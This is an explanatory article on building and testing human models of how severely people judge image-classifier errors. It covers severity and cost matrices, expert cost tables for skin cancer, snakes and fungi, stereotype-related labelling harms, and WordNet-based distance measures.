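# Ranking image classifier errors from explicable to egregious: how to build and test a model of human judgement

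## What a model of error severity is

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Every classifier sometimes returns a wrong label, and people mind some errors more than others. Most people can understand why a classifier would label a picture of a truck "car", but would be baffled if it labelled the same picture "frog". A human model of error severity is any table or function that predicts how severely people will judge a given misclassification. The scale runs from explicable errors, which people find understandable or reasonable, to egregious errors, which people find absurd, alarming or offensive. Both terms come from *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020), whose examples of egregious errors include a dog labelled an airplane and, worse, a person labelled a primate.

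### From an image to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The classifier puts these numbers through a function with many adjustable weights to produce one score for each class on its list. The scores can be of any size, positive or negative, so a step called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier normally chooses the class with the highest probability as the label, which here is chicken.

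The weights come from training on images whose true class is known. The true class is usually written as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of that class. Any two of these codes are the same distance apart (√2), so in this notation a truck is as far from a car as from a frog. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In the example, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, if the picture shows a chicken, and −log 0.10, about 2.30, if it shows a dog.

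Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class. Suppose two classifiers process the same picture of a truck and both give "truck" a probability of 0.2. One gives car 0.7 and frog 0.1, and the other reverses those two values. Both have a loss of −log 0.2, about 1.61. A training step then lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to the probability that class received, regardless of which class it is. Olmo and colleagues write that cross-entropy penalises all misclassifications equally, by which they mean that the identity of the wrong class doesn't affect the loss. A confident error still has a higher loss than a hesitant one.

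Accuracy, the share of images with the right label, is cruder still. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) describes such measures as pass/fail. If the true label is "house cat", every other label counts as incorrect. *H²EDL* (2026) points out that in medicine, confusing two kinds of harmless mole lowers accuracy as much as calling a melanoma benign.

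Improving accuracy might be enough to solve the problem. Trucks look more like cars than like frogs, so even an ordinary classifier will tend to make the milder error, and a better classifier might make fewer errors of both sorts. The organisers of ImageNet, the main image classification contest in the early 2010s, once took roughly this view. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) recounts that they tried a measure that graded errors by their distance in a hierarchy of categories, found that it ranked the entrants the same way as simpler measures did, and dropped it.

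That result has not held up in general. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, *H²EDL* compared an ordinary classifier with one built around the hierarchy of aircraft types. Their accuracy was indistinguishable, but when the hierarchical classifier was wrong, its answer had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, against 38.9% for the ordinary one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that measures severity as the number of taxonomic ranks between the answer and the truth, found that more accurate models tended to make milder errors, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between accuracy and severity. However, the model with the mildest errors overall came 12th of 18 on accuracy.

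The benchmark also shows that mean mistake severity, the average severity of a classifier's errors alone, can make the better of two classifiers look worse. One version of BioCLIP-2, a specialist biology model, named the right phylum 98.5% of the time, and its errors on the remaining 1.5% had an average severity of 1.00. Llama-3.2-Vision got the phylum wrong 45% of the time, but its errors had an average severity of only 0.16. BioCLIP-2's average was higher because its few errors were on the hardest images, while Llama-3.2-Vision's average included many near misses on easy ones.

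### The severity matrix

The simplest model of error severity is a severity matrix, a table with true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns. Here is an example for four classes, with made-up figures on a scale from 0 to 10.

| True class | Predicted car | Predicted truck | Predicted cat | Predicted frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car** | 0 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| **Truck** | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| **Cat** | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
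| **Frog** | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

A larger entry means a worse error. The diagonal holds the correct predictions, which have no severity. Every other entry is a class-level score, a single number that applies to all errors of that kind. For example, the 1 in the truck row applies to every truck that the classifier labels as a car, whether the photograph is clear or a hedge hides half the vehicle. An image-level score would grade each photograph separately.

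The table can give a mistake and its reverse different scores. In the example, a truck labelled "car" scores 1 and a car labelled "truck" scores 2, on the guess that people use "car" more loosely than "truck". Real asymmetries can be much larger. Labelling a person a primate is a grave insult, while the reverse mistake is at worst odd. Bertinetto and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that mistakes a person at the roadside for a tree; the reverse mistake might only make the car brake unnecessarily. A table taken directly from distances in a tree of categories cannot represent these asymmetries, because the distance between two categories is the same in both directions.

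Asymmetry also doubles the number of severity scores needed. A list of n classes has n(n − 1) possible errors, which is 12 for the table above and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet benchmark. Olmo and colleagues count 4,950 pairs for a 100-class benchmark, but that assumes one score per pair. Scoring each direction separately would take 9,900.

A similarity matrix is the same table with the scale reversed, so a larger entry means a more acceptable error. On the scale used here, subtracting each severity from 10 gives the similarity: truck-to-car becomes 9, truck-to-frog becomes 1 and the diagonal becomes 10. The direction of a published table is easy to mistake. Olmo and colleagues describe their matrix as holding "penalties", yet their proofs require the explicable error to have the *larger* entry, which makes it a similarity matrix. Some other published tables swap the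 rows and columns. Before reusing a table, it helps to check the direction of its scale and whether its rows and columns are swapped, using an error whose severity is obvious.

### Cost matrices and robot plans

Tables of this shape are older than modern image classifiers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the theory of the cost matrix, in which each entry is the cost of predicting one class when another is true. Elkan's rows are the predicted classes. The best prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable class. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

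Elkan also showed that such a table can easily go wrong. One well-known credit dataset came with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. The two refusals should have the same cost, because the bank's cash is the same after either, but one cost was measured against a different baseline from the rest. A severity matrix can have the same problem if some entries reflect how surprised people were and others reflect how much harm they feared.

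A severity matrix predicts how severe people will judge each error to be, so their judgements can prove it wrong. This differs from a cost matrix, where the user, such as a bank, may set the costs.

The idea of grading a machine's behaviour against human expectations came from robot planning. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagined a robot whose task is to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan, but a person who does not know about the trouble will be appalled. So besides a model of its own abilities the robot needs a model of those abilities as the person imagines them. It should then choose the plan π that minimises

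cost(π) + α · dist(π, π*)

where π* is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much the difference matters.

The person's expectations can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them from labels. People watch a plan unfold and label each action with the task it seems to serve. They leave the label empty if they can't think of a task the action serves, such as when a rover drives back to the square it has just left. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions with a non-empty label.

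Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, modelled how explicable people find a robot's plan. Their opening example is a self-driving car whose sharp, precise lane changes seem reckless to its passenger, even though its sensors make them safe. They computed three distances between the robot's plan and the expected one, based on the actions, the causal links between actions and the sequence of states. They then asked people to mark each action as explicable or not, and fitted a regression from the distances to the people's scores. After that, a planner could estimate how explicable a new plan would be without asking anyone. The same method yields a model of error severity if we replace the plans with labels and fit a regression from a computable distance between labels to people's severity scores.

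Olmo and colleagues, including Kambhampati, who also co-wrote both planning papers, made that replacement in 2020. They kept the notion of a human expectation, which they write as M^h, but used a table of pairwise similarities between class labels in place of the planning work's structured model of the robot. They explicitly assume that the further the predicted label is in meaning from the true one, the less explicable people will find the error. This is plausible for trucks and frogs, but whether it holds across a whole table is an empirical question that much of the work on severity models tries to answer.

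*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook, distinguishes explicable behaviour, which fits any one of the plans a person would expect, from predictable behaviour, which lets the person guess what comes next. This distinction from planning also applies to classifier errors. People can find it understandable that a classifier labels a truck "car" without having foreseen that this particular classifier would make that mistake on that picture.

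A severity matrix treats people's expectations as fixed. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) criticised earlier planning methods for the same assumption, because people revise their expectations as they watch. Someone who has seen a robot fly, for example, will expect it to fly again. Similarly, a user who has seen a classifier confuse ships with airplanes every day for a month may well have stopped finding the error strange, but its severity score in the matrix will be the same.

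### An order, a scale or a cut-off

A severity matrix can support claims of quite different strength, and it is worth knowing which one a given use depends on.

The weakest model of error severity only puts errors in order of severity. For a truck, "frog" is worse than "cat" and "cat" is worse than "car". An order within one row of the table, which covers a single true class, is easier to establish than an order over the whole table. Olmo and colleagues had their raters score one true class at a time, so comparing a truck labelled "frog" with a cat labelled "car" assumes that the raters used the scale the same way from one question to the next.

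A scale requires more than an order, because the gaps between the numbers must be meaningful if anyone is to average them. Suppose one classifier makes nine truck-to-car errors and one truck-to-frog error, and another makes ten cat-to-frog errors. With the severities in the table (1, 9 and 5), the first classifier averages 1.8 and the second 5, so the first looks much better. If the severities are instead 1, 90 and 2, the order of the three errors is the same, but the first classifier averages 9.9 and the second 2. The order alone cannot determine which set of numbers is right. Elkan notes that multiplying every entry of a cost matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. The unit and zero point can therefore be chosen freely, and only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

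Ratings do not automatically produce a scale of this kind. Olmo and colleagues used five answers, from "Highly Unreasonable" to "Highly Reasonable", scored them 0 to 4 and averaged them, which assumes that the steps are equal. Ratings can also change without changing the order of the errors. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) found that people rated errors of colour and type in image descriptions as more severe when they could see the image, but the ranking of the error types did not change.

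The third claim is a cut-off, a point on the scale beyond which an error counts as egregious. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) set one by splitting errors into "human-like" and "non-human". In its test on 37 breeds of cat and dog, confusing two breeds of dog was human-like and confusing a dog with a cat was non-human. For skin lesions, an error was non-human if it confused benign with malignant. A rule like this is easy to apply and leaves no room for argument over individual cases.

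It is less clear that people would draw the line in the same place. On the pets, 1,843 of the classifier's 4,280 errors (43%) crossed it, which is a large share to call egregious. If the classes also included trucks and frogs, labelling a cat a dog would probably be one of the milder errors. For the skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that doctors also make some of the "non-human" errors, but they keep the line because those errors are harmful. So where to put the cut-off depends on the classes and on whether "bad" means surprising, annoying or dangerous.

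### Where the numbers come from

A ranking can come from three main sources. A label hierarchy is a tree of categories, such as the one in the lexical database WordNet. It ranks an error by how far up the tree one has to go to find a category that contains both the true and the predicted class. Similarity judgements come from people who compare pictures or words, usually with no mention of a classifier, and the ranking treats a confusion between similar things as a mild error. Direct ratings come from people who score how bad or how reasonable the error itself is. Developers can use any of these rankings to weight errors during training, to choose a safer label when the classifier is unsure, and to score classifiers on the severity of their errors as well as the number.

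## Choosing which kind of severity to measure

People may call an error bad because it surprises them, annoys them while they use the software, leads to a damaging outcome, or demeans the people in the picture. An error can be severe in one sense and mild in another. If researchers ask only how "bad" an error is, each rater has to pick a meaning, and the average score will mix these meanings and be hard to interpret.

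### Surprise and annoyance

Olmo and colleagues set out to measure surprise. The worst answer on their rating scale was "Highly Unreasonable", followed by the word "surprised" in brackets. How much an error surprises people depends on what they expect of a classifier. Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) investigated those expectations in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*. They altered pictures of tools from ten categories in 17 ways, then compared people's errors, the errors of six popular classifiers, and how well people expected the classifiers to do.

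None of the alterations impaired people much. Their errors were mostly functional confusions, which presumably means mistaking one tool for another with a similar use. Almost all the alterations made nearly every classifier worse, often catastrophically. Yet people's expectations of the classifiers were closer to the pattern of human error than to what the classifiers did. So people seem to expect a classifier to fail where a person would, and an error that no person would make is likely to surprise them.

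This gives some support to having a human model of error severity grade errors by how much they resemble human mistakes. But it also means that surprise ratings depend on the raters' experience. An engineer who has watched classifiers fail for years may find very few errors surprising. People now use AI far more than in 2021, so their expectations may have changed too. The functional confusions may also be specific to tools, since it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for frogs and cats.

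Annoyance depends more on how an error gets in the user's way. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, studied labelling errors in a phone's photo search, where a user types an object's name and the phone shows the pictures a classifier has tagged with it. If the classifier wrongly tags a picture with "bowl", that picture appears in the results for "bowl". Enough of these errors will push the right pictures off the page.

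The most explicable errors can be the most annoying, because they are the most common. One cup tagged as a bowl surprises nobody, but fifty of them make a search for bowls useless. Users may never see a more absurd error, such as a dog tagged as an airplane, if they never search for airplanes. A severity matrix scores one error at a time, so anyone measuring annoyance has to decide whether raters should imagine meeting the error once or every day. A later section describes the annoyance ratings that Christie and colleagues collected directly.

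### The kangaroo and the car

Olmo and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier that labelled a picture of a kangaroo "bottle". They compare this with a hypothetical error, labelling the kangaroo "boy", and ask which would be worse in a self-driving car in Australia. With no task in mind, people may find "boy" inexplicable. But a car that labels the kangaroo "boy" will stop, as it should, while one that labels it "bottle" may drive on.

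The table below sets the two kinds of severity side by side. The strangeness scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| A kangaroo labelled as | Strangeness | What the car does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 9 | Stops | Same as with the right label |
| Bottle | 7 | Drives on | Possible collision |

The last two columns show how to use the task to work out the extra loss an error causes. The method is to list the action that follows each label, then work out what that action leads to when the true class is something else. If a(j) is the action that follows label j, the extra loss from labelling class i as class j is the loss from taking action a(j) when the true class is i, minus the loss from taking the right action. Two labels that lead to the same action cause the same extra loss, however different their meanings. In this car, "boy", "kangaroo" and "cow" could be interchangeable.

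That conclusion depends on the car's software. If the software swerves to avoid a child but only brakes for an animal, or predicts that a boy and a kangaroo will move differently, the label does matter. The same error would also have different consequences in another product. In a wildlife survey that uses the labels to count kangaroos, labelling a kangaroo "boy" or "bottle" would make the count one too low in either case.

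The example's claim about surprise is less certain. Olmo and colleagues suggest that people may find "boy" inexplicable, but they did not ask anyone to compare it with "bottle". A boy and a kangaroo are both living things, so some raters might find "bottle" stranger. The example still shows that the two rankings can differ, because the calculation of cost ignores strangeness.

Olmo and colleagues conclude that general sources such as WordNet are unsuitable for measuring this kind of severity, and that asking people about pairs of classes is the only choice. But the question would have to be different from the one they asked, because raters who score how reasonable an error is, without knowing what the car will do next, can't take braking into account.

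### Cost tables for skin, snakes and fungi

In medicine, experts who know the consequences of an error can write the table themselves. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for seven diagnoses: two cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma), one precancerous condition and four benign conditions. The sizes of the rewards and penalties depend on the type of skin cancer, since melanoma kills more people than the others and is worse to miss.

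The researchers first trained a classifier in the ordinary way. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model on top of it. This model proposes a diagnosis and receives the table's entry as its reward. In a test set of 1,511 images, the first model detected 61.4% of the melanomas and the second 79.5%, mostly by catching melanomas that the first had misclassified as moles. The second model made more errors in total, 333 against 298, but it was still better by the dermatologists' standards because it made fewer of the errors they most wanted to avoid.

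The seriousness of an error also depended on the clinical setting. Monitoring a melanoma instead of cutting it out could be fatal if the patient will not be coming back. In another test, Barata and colleagues looked at patients with many moles who return for regular checks, and here the experts set only a moderate penalty for the same decision. Most melanomas that doctors find during such monitoring grow slowly and have not yet invaded deeper tissue, so a short delay is acceptable.

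Distances in a tree of diagnoses would not capture most of this. They are the same in both directions, so calling a melanoma a mole would count as no worse than calling a mole a melanoma, even though only the first error leaves a cancer untreated.

SnakeCLEF and FungiCLEF, two annual contests in identifying species from photographs, publish their cost tables in full. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023* (Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues) gives one table for snakes. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues) gives several for fungi, including one that counts only confusions between edible and poisonous species and one that adds a cost of 1 for any wrong species. In the table below, "dangerous" means venomous for snakes and poisonous for fungi.

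| Error | Snakes | Fungi, edibility only | Fungi, edibility and species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless species called another harmless species | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless species called a dangerous one | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous species called another dangerous species | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous species called a harmless one | 5 | 100 | 101 |

The right species always has a cost of 0. Suppose a classifier has narrowed a photograph down to two snakes, one venomous with probability p and one harmless with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is 5p for answering with the harmless species and 2(1 − p) for answering with the venomous one, so the venomous answer has the lower expected cost when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. With the edibility costs for fungi, where p is the probability of the poisonous species, the poisonous answer has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. Adding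 the cost for a wrong species raises that threshold to 2/103, or about 1.9%.

Some difference between the penalties for snakes and fungi makes sense, because leaving an edible mushroom uneaten does very little harm, whereas an unneeded dose of antivenom wastes a scarce drug and can cause a severe or even fatal allergic reaction. But neither set of penalties came from measuring outcomes. The snake contest's organisers chose theirs to illustrate that one error is worse than the other, and state that they do not claim to reflect practical risks. They write that the real harm would depend on what happens after the identification, including the venom's potency, the antivenom's side effects and the patient's condition.

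They also assumed, for simplicity, a universal antivenom that works on every venomous bite and does no serious harm to a healthy person. If so, a doctor who mistakes one venomous snake for another will still give the right treatment, and it is not clear why they penalized this error twice as heavily as confusing two harmless species. In reality, there are hundreds of antivenoms, each effective against certain species, so a realistic table would need different penalties for different pairs of venomous snakes.

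Illustrative numbers can stay in use for a long time once a benchmark uses them. Picek, Hrúz and Durso kept the snake costs in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* so that teams could compare their results with the previous year's. According to ImageCLEF, the 2024 fungi contest again used 100 and 1. *FungiTastic* (2025), a later benchmark, used the same two numbers.

The fungi contest had another table for biologists who want to discover species. The penalty for missing a species that was not in the training data is 10, because the discovery may be lost. The penalty for calling a known species "unknown" is only 0.1, since someone can check it. Biologists and mushroom pickers could be looking at the same photographs, but neither group would have much use for the other's penalties.

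The choice of table changed which classifier looked better. In the final results of the 2023 fungi contest, the team word2vector had a lower plain error rate than the team stefanwolf, 38.0% against 41.7%. But stefanwolf had a lower average edibility cost, 0.194 against 0.268, because it mistook only 6.73% of the poisonous specimens for edible ones, while word2vector mistook 9.73%. A third team was best on both measures, so the two kinds of severity don't always conflict.

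Cost tables also changed what the teams built. *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry in the snake contest. When the classifier was unsure of a photograph, the team checked its five most probable species and labelled the snake venomous if any of them was. This rule raised their score on the public test from 91.98% to 93.65%. *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification* (2024) describes a similar step for fungi, which rules out an edible answer when there is a significant chance that the specimen is poisonous.

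The snake rule ignores how probable the venomous species is. If the classifier is unsure overall, a venomous snake in fifth place with a probability of 2% is enough to trigger it. This may be a good tactic under the contest's scoring, but in a clinic it could waste a lot of antivenom. So if the entries in a cost table are rough guesses, it is worth checking how much the classifier's behaviour would change under other plausible values. Barata and colleagues did this and found that modifying their reward table either made little difference or worsened the results.

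### Demeaning labels

In 2015 Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas". Google responded by removing gorillas from its image labels, according to the headline of a news article that Olmo and colleagues cite. Removing the label deletes a column of the severity matrix, so the classifier can no longer make the insulting error, but it also can't label a photograph of a gorilla correctly.

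Similarity measures would not have predicted how bad this error was. People and gorillas are both primates, so they are close in a biological tree, and a self-driving car should stop for either. The label is egregious because racists have a long history of comparing Black people to apes. A rater has to know that history to score the error properly, and the score has to depend on who is in the picture.

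Most demeaning errors are less notorious, and researchers can easily misjudge which ones people mind. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States whether Americans stereotypically associate each of the 80 kinds of object in a standard image dataset with men, women or neither. More than half of those asked reported a gender stereotype for only 13 of the objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody reported one for 18 others, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as part of a stereotype about men and technology.

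They then tested whether errors that fit a stereotype do harm. In an experiment, 600 people saw a page of search results with one kind of error, such as pictures of women wrongly tagged "oven", pictures of men wrongly tagged "oven", or pictures of women wrongly tagged "bowl". Afterwards the researchers measured the participants' beliefs and attitudes about women and how the participants labelled new pictures. They found no statistically significant differences between the groups. They suspect such effects are too slow and diffuse for this kind of experiment to detect.

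People did report that the errors felt harmful. In a second experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). They rated errors that fit a stereotype 0.62 points higher on average than neutral ones. The difference was 1.06 points for women and 0.18 for men, though the difference for men was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

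A larger experiment, with 300 people and more kinds of object, gave the clearest example of an average hiding disagreement between groups. It compared errors that reinforce a stereotype, such as labelling a picture of a woman "skirt", with errors that violate one, such as giving the same label to a picture of a man. Participants as a whole rated the two kinds of error almost equally harmful, because women rated the reinforcing errors 0.25 points worse and men rated the violating errors 0.34 points worse. A severity matrix built from the averages would therefore miss the effect of who is in the picture, which mattered to both groups.

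An average can also hide strong feelings in a small group. Suppose one of ten raters belongs to the group that an error insults and rates the error 9, while the other nine rate it 4. The mean is 4.5, so the error looks moderate. An error that all ten find mildly silly and rate 5 would rank as worse.

Reporting ratings separately for each group shows these differences but doesn't settle whose ratings should count. Wang and colleagues found that men's stronger objection to stereotype-violating errors was mainly about things people wear. For example, men tended to mind the label "lipstick" on a picture of a man more than women did. The researchers suggest this may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that if so, developers should give the objection less weight.

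One objection is that developers would then be deciding whose feelings are legitimate. Wang and colleagues accept that this qualifies their earlier claim that researchers should take people at their word about harm. But weighting every objection equally is also a moral choice, and it could lead developers to work hardest to prevent errors that bother people only because of a prejudice. I do not expect a rating survey to settle this, but it can record the reasons people give along with their scores, as Wang and colleagues did in their first survey, so that others can see what any weighting leaves out.

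### What to write down before collecting data

The first decision is whose judgement the table should predict. Averaging over experts is no safer than averaging over the public. For the patients with many moles, Barata and colleagues asked ten dermatologists how high the probability of cancer must be before they would cut a lesion out. Doctors following the classifier at the median threshold would have removed 14 of 55 melanomas, and more than three harmless lesions from each of 13 of the 524 patients. At the most cautious expert's threshold, they would have removed 27 melanomas, and more than three harmless lesions from each of 98 patients. The patients might have chosen a different threshold again, and Barata and colleagues list not asking them as a limitation. They suggest that doctors and patients could draw up such tables together.

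The task description given to raters should include who will see the label, what they will do with it and whether a wrong label is easy to correct, so that raters don't have to imagine the setting. Each question should also state the kind of severity being rated. "How surprised would you be?" and "How much harm could this do?" should therefore be separate questions, with their results in separate tables.

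It also helps to describe the worst error in a full sentence, with the true class first, because people easily reverse the true and predicted classes. ImageCLEF's *SnakeCLEF 2023* page states that calling a harmless snake venomous carries no penalty, then lists a penalty of 2 for it. Hu and colleagues write that calling a harmless snake venomous is unacceptable, just before introducing a rule that deliberately does this. Later in the paper, they correctly describe the unacceptable error as calling a venomous snake harmless.

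The remaining choice is between class-level and image-level scores. Class-level scores need far fewer ratings, and they suit cases where every error of a kind has roughly the same consequences, such as a venomous snake labelled harmless. They work less well where how bad an error is depends on the picture. For example, Wang and colleagues found that people react differently to the wrong label "oven" on a picture of a woman than on a picture of a man. A table that lists only objects can't record that difference. The table could instead have separate rows for pictures of women and pictures of men, or raters could grade each image separately, which also allows for blurred or ambiguous photographs.

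## Ranking errors by distance in a label hierarchy

A label hierarchy is the easiest source of class-level scores because it already exists. Biologists maintain trees of species, and WordNet places each English noun below a more general one. A beagle is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of mammal, and so on up to "entity". A program can measure the distance between any two classes in the tree and fill in a whole severity matrix without human raters. This method assumes that people find an error worse the further apart the two classes are in the tree, which is only roughly true.

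### From labels to a matrix

The first step is to match each class to a node in the hierarchy. A node in WordNet stands for one sense of a word, so a name with several meanings has several nodes. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so they are already matched. For other datasets, someone has to choose the senses, and automatic choices can be badly wrong. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) used a WordNet mapping for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The mapping had the wrong sense for 21 of the classes. For example, it matched "tiger" to the sense that means a fierce person.

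Correcting the senses didn't change Vera's conclusion about how well a simple program learns invented words that cover two kinds of thing. Wrong senses matter more in a severity matrix, because someone may rely on any single entry. With 21 of 100 classes misplaced, 3,738 of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries (38%) involve at least one misplaced class. Comparing WordNet's definition of each sense with a few pictures from the class should catch most of these mistakes.

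The second step is to prune the hierarchy to a tree, since some WordNet nodes have more than one parent. Bertinetto and colleagues kept only the longest path from each class to the top, breaking ties by choosing the path that added the fewest new nodes. They also removed nodes with a single child, since these don't separate any classes.

The top of their tree was then "entity", which includes abstract concepts, rather than "physical entity" as they had expected. This happened because WordNet attaches three classes (bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights) to abstract senses of "sphere" and "sign". Without a correction, confusing a traffic light with a lamppost would have ranked among the worst possible errors. They reattached the three classes by hand, and the final tree had 608 classes and a height of 13.

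The remaining steps are to choose a distance or similarity measure, compute it for every pair of classes, convert any similarities to distances by subtracting them from 1, and write the results into the table.

### Four measures on one small tree

The choice of measure can change which of two errors counts as worse. Here is an invented tree with eight classes:

- object
  - vehicle
    - car
    - truck
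  - animal
    - frog
    - bird
      - robin
      - duck
    - mammal
      - cat
      - dog
        - beagle
        - poodle

The **LCA height** of two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific category that contains both. This height is the number of steps on the longest path from the ancestor down to a class. The LCA of car and truck is "vehicle", which has a height of 1. The LCA of truck and frog is "object", which has a height of 4 because its longest path, down to "beagle", has four steps.

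**Path similarity** is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two classes. Car and truck are two edges apart, so their similarity is 1/3.

**Wu–Palmer similarity** is higher when the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of two classes is deep in the tree compared with the classes themselves. For classes a and b, it equals 2 × depth(LCA) / (depth(a) + depth(b)), where the top node has depth 1.

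The **Jiang–Conrath distance** also uses word counts. The information content of a category, IC(c), is −log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of mentions in some body of text that refer to the category or anything below it. Rare categories have a high information content. The distance between categories a and b is IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 × IC(LCA), where LCA is their lowest common ancestor.

Suppose a text mentions things in the tree 64 times. Cars and trucks get 16 mentions each, frogs get 4, and beagles, poodles and robins get 1 each. Dogs of all kinds get 16 and animals of all kinds get 32. The information content is then 2 for "truck", 4 for "frog" and 6 for "beagle".

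| Error | Edges | Path similarity | LCA height | Wu–Palmer similarity | Jiang–Conrath distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck labelled car | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Beagle labelled poodle | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Beagle labelled robin | 5 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.44 | 10 |
| Truck labelled frog | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.33 | 6 |

LCA height and Wu–Palmer similarity rank labelling a truck "frog" as a worse error than labelling a beagle "robin", but path similarity and Jiang–Conrath distance reverse that order. Path similarity does so because "frog" is directly below "animal" in this tree, so the path from "truck" is short, while the extra levels for dogs and birds lengthen the path from "beagle" to "robin".

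The Jiang–Conrath result arises because some of the words are rare. By this measure, even labelling a beagle "poodle" is worse than labelling a truck "frog", because people seldom mention either breed. Word counts from a text about dog shows would give a different order.

LCA height presumably ranks these errors as most people would, but it can depend on classes that have nothing to do with the error. If the classifier had a single class for dogs instead of one for each breed, the height of "animal" would fall from 3 to 2. Labelling a robin "frog" would then count as a milder error, although neither class had changed.

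Bertinetto and colleagues tried the Jiang–Conrath distance in their experiments and saw no meaningful difference from LCA height. This is somewhat reassuring for comparing classifiers by average severity, but less so for deciding which of two particular errors is worse, because differences between single entries can cancel out in an average.

### Hierarchical cost since 2010

The use of LCA height for image errors goes back to 2010, when Deng, Berg and colleagues defined a "hierarchical cost" in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* The cost of a wrong label is the height of its LCA with the true label, or zero if it is a more specific version of the true label. For a picture labelled "sailboat", the cost is 0 for "catamaran", 2 for "galleon", 5 for a kind of ship and 6 for a kind of aircraft. The cost jumps from 2 to 5 in a single step up the tree because a node's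 height is the length of the longest branch below it.

The exception makes the cost table slightly asymmetric, since labelling a catamaran "sailboat" has a cost. It can also assign zero cost to a real error. Deng and colleagues point out that the sailboat in the picture may be a trimaran, in which case "catamaran" is wrong. If all of a classifier's classes are at the tips of the tree, as in the small example, the exception never applies and the table is symmetric, so any asymmetry that matters has to be added by hand.

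Deng and colleagues also found that WordNet predicts which classes a classifier will confuse. Their classifiers rarely mixed up animals with artefacts and made most of their errors between closer classes. Groups of classes with a smaller average LCA height were harder to tell apart. For example, accuracy on 200 randomly chosen classes was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus. They called this link between WordNet and classifier errors surprising, because WordNet's creators built it to study language.

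Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether the content of the tree matters by shuffling its nodes at random and training classifiers to prefer errors that were close in the shuffled tree. These classifiers were much worse at this than classifiers trained with the real tree, so the real tree must reflect something about how the classes look.

Both findings are about which errors classifiers make, and neither involved asking people how bad the errors are. They are still indirectly relevant to human judgement, since people may well forgive confusions between things that look alike. But if that is why the tree works, a direct measure of visual similarity could work better. In Vera's experiment, the program learned a word less accurately when the word's two categories looked very different to it. WordNet distance made no detectable difference once Vera had accounted for visual distance. The program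 had no access to meanings, though, so this doesn't show that meaning is unimportant to people.

Both groups also warn that LCA height works like a logarithm. The number of classes below a node grows roughly exponentially with its height, so going from a height of 10 to 11 adds far more classes than going from 2 to 3, but averaging LCA heights treats those steps as equal.

Olmo and colleagues used path similarity to fill their WordNet matrix. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with six animal classes and four vehicle classes, the animals and the vehicles each form a visible block of higher similarities. But path similarity never reaches zero, because WordNet connects every noun to every other. In the small tree, "truck" has a similarity of 0.33 to "car" and 0.20 to "frog", so the absurd answer for a truck gets 60% as much credit as the reasonable one.

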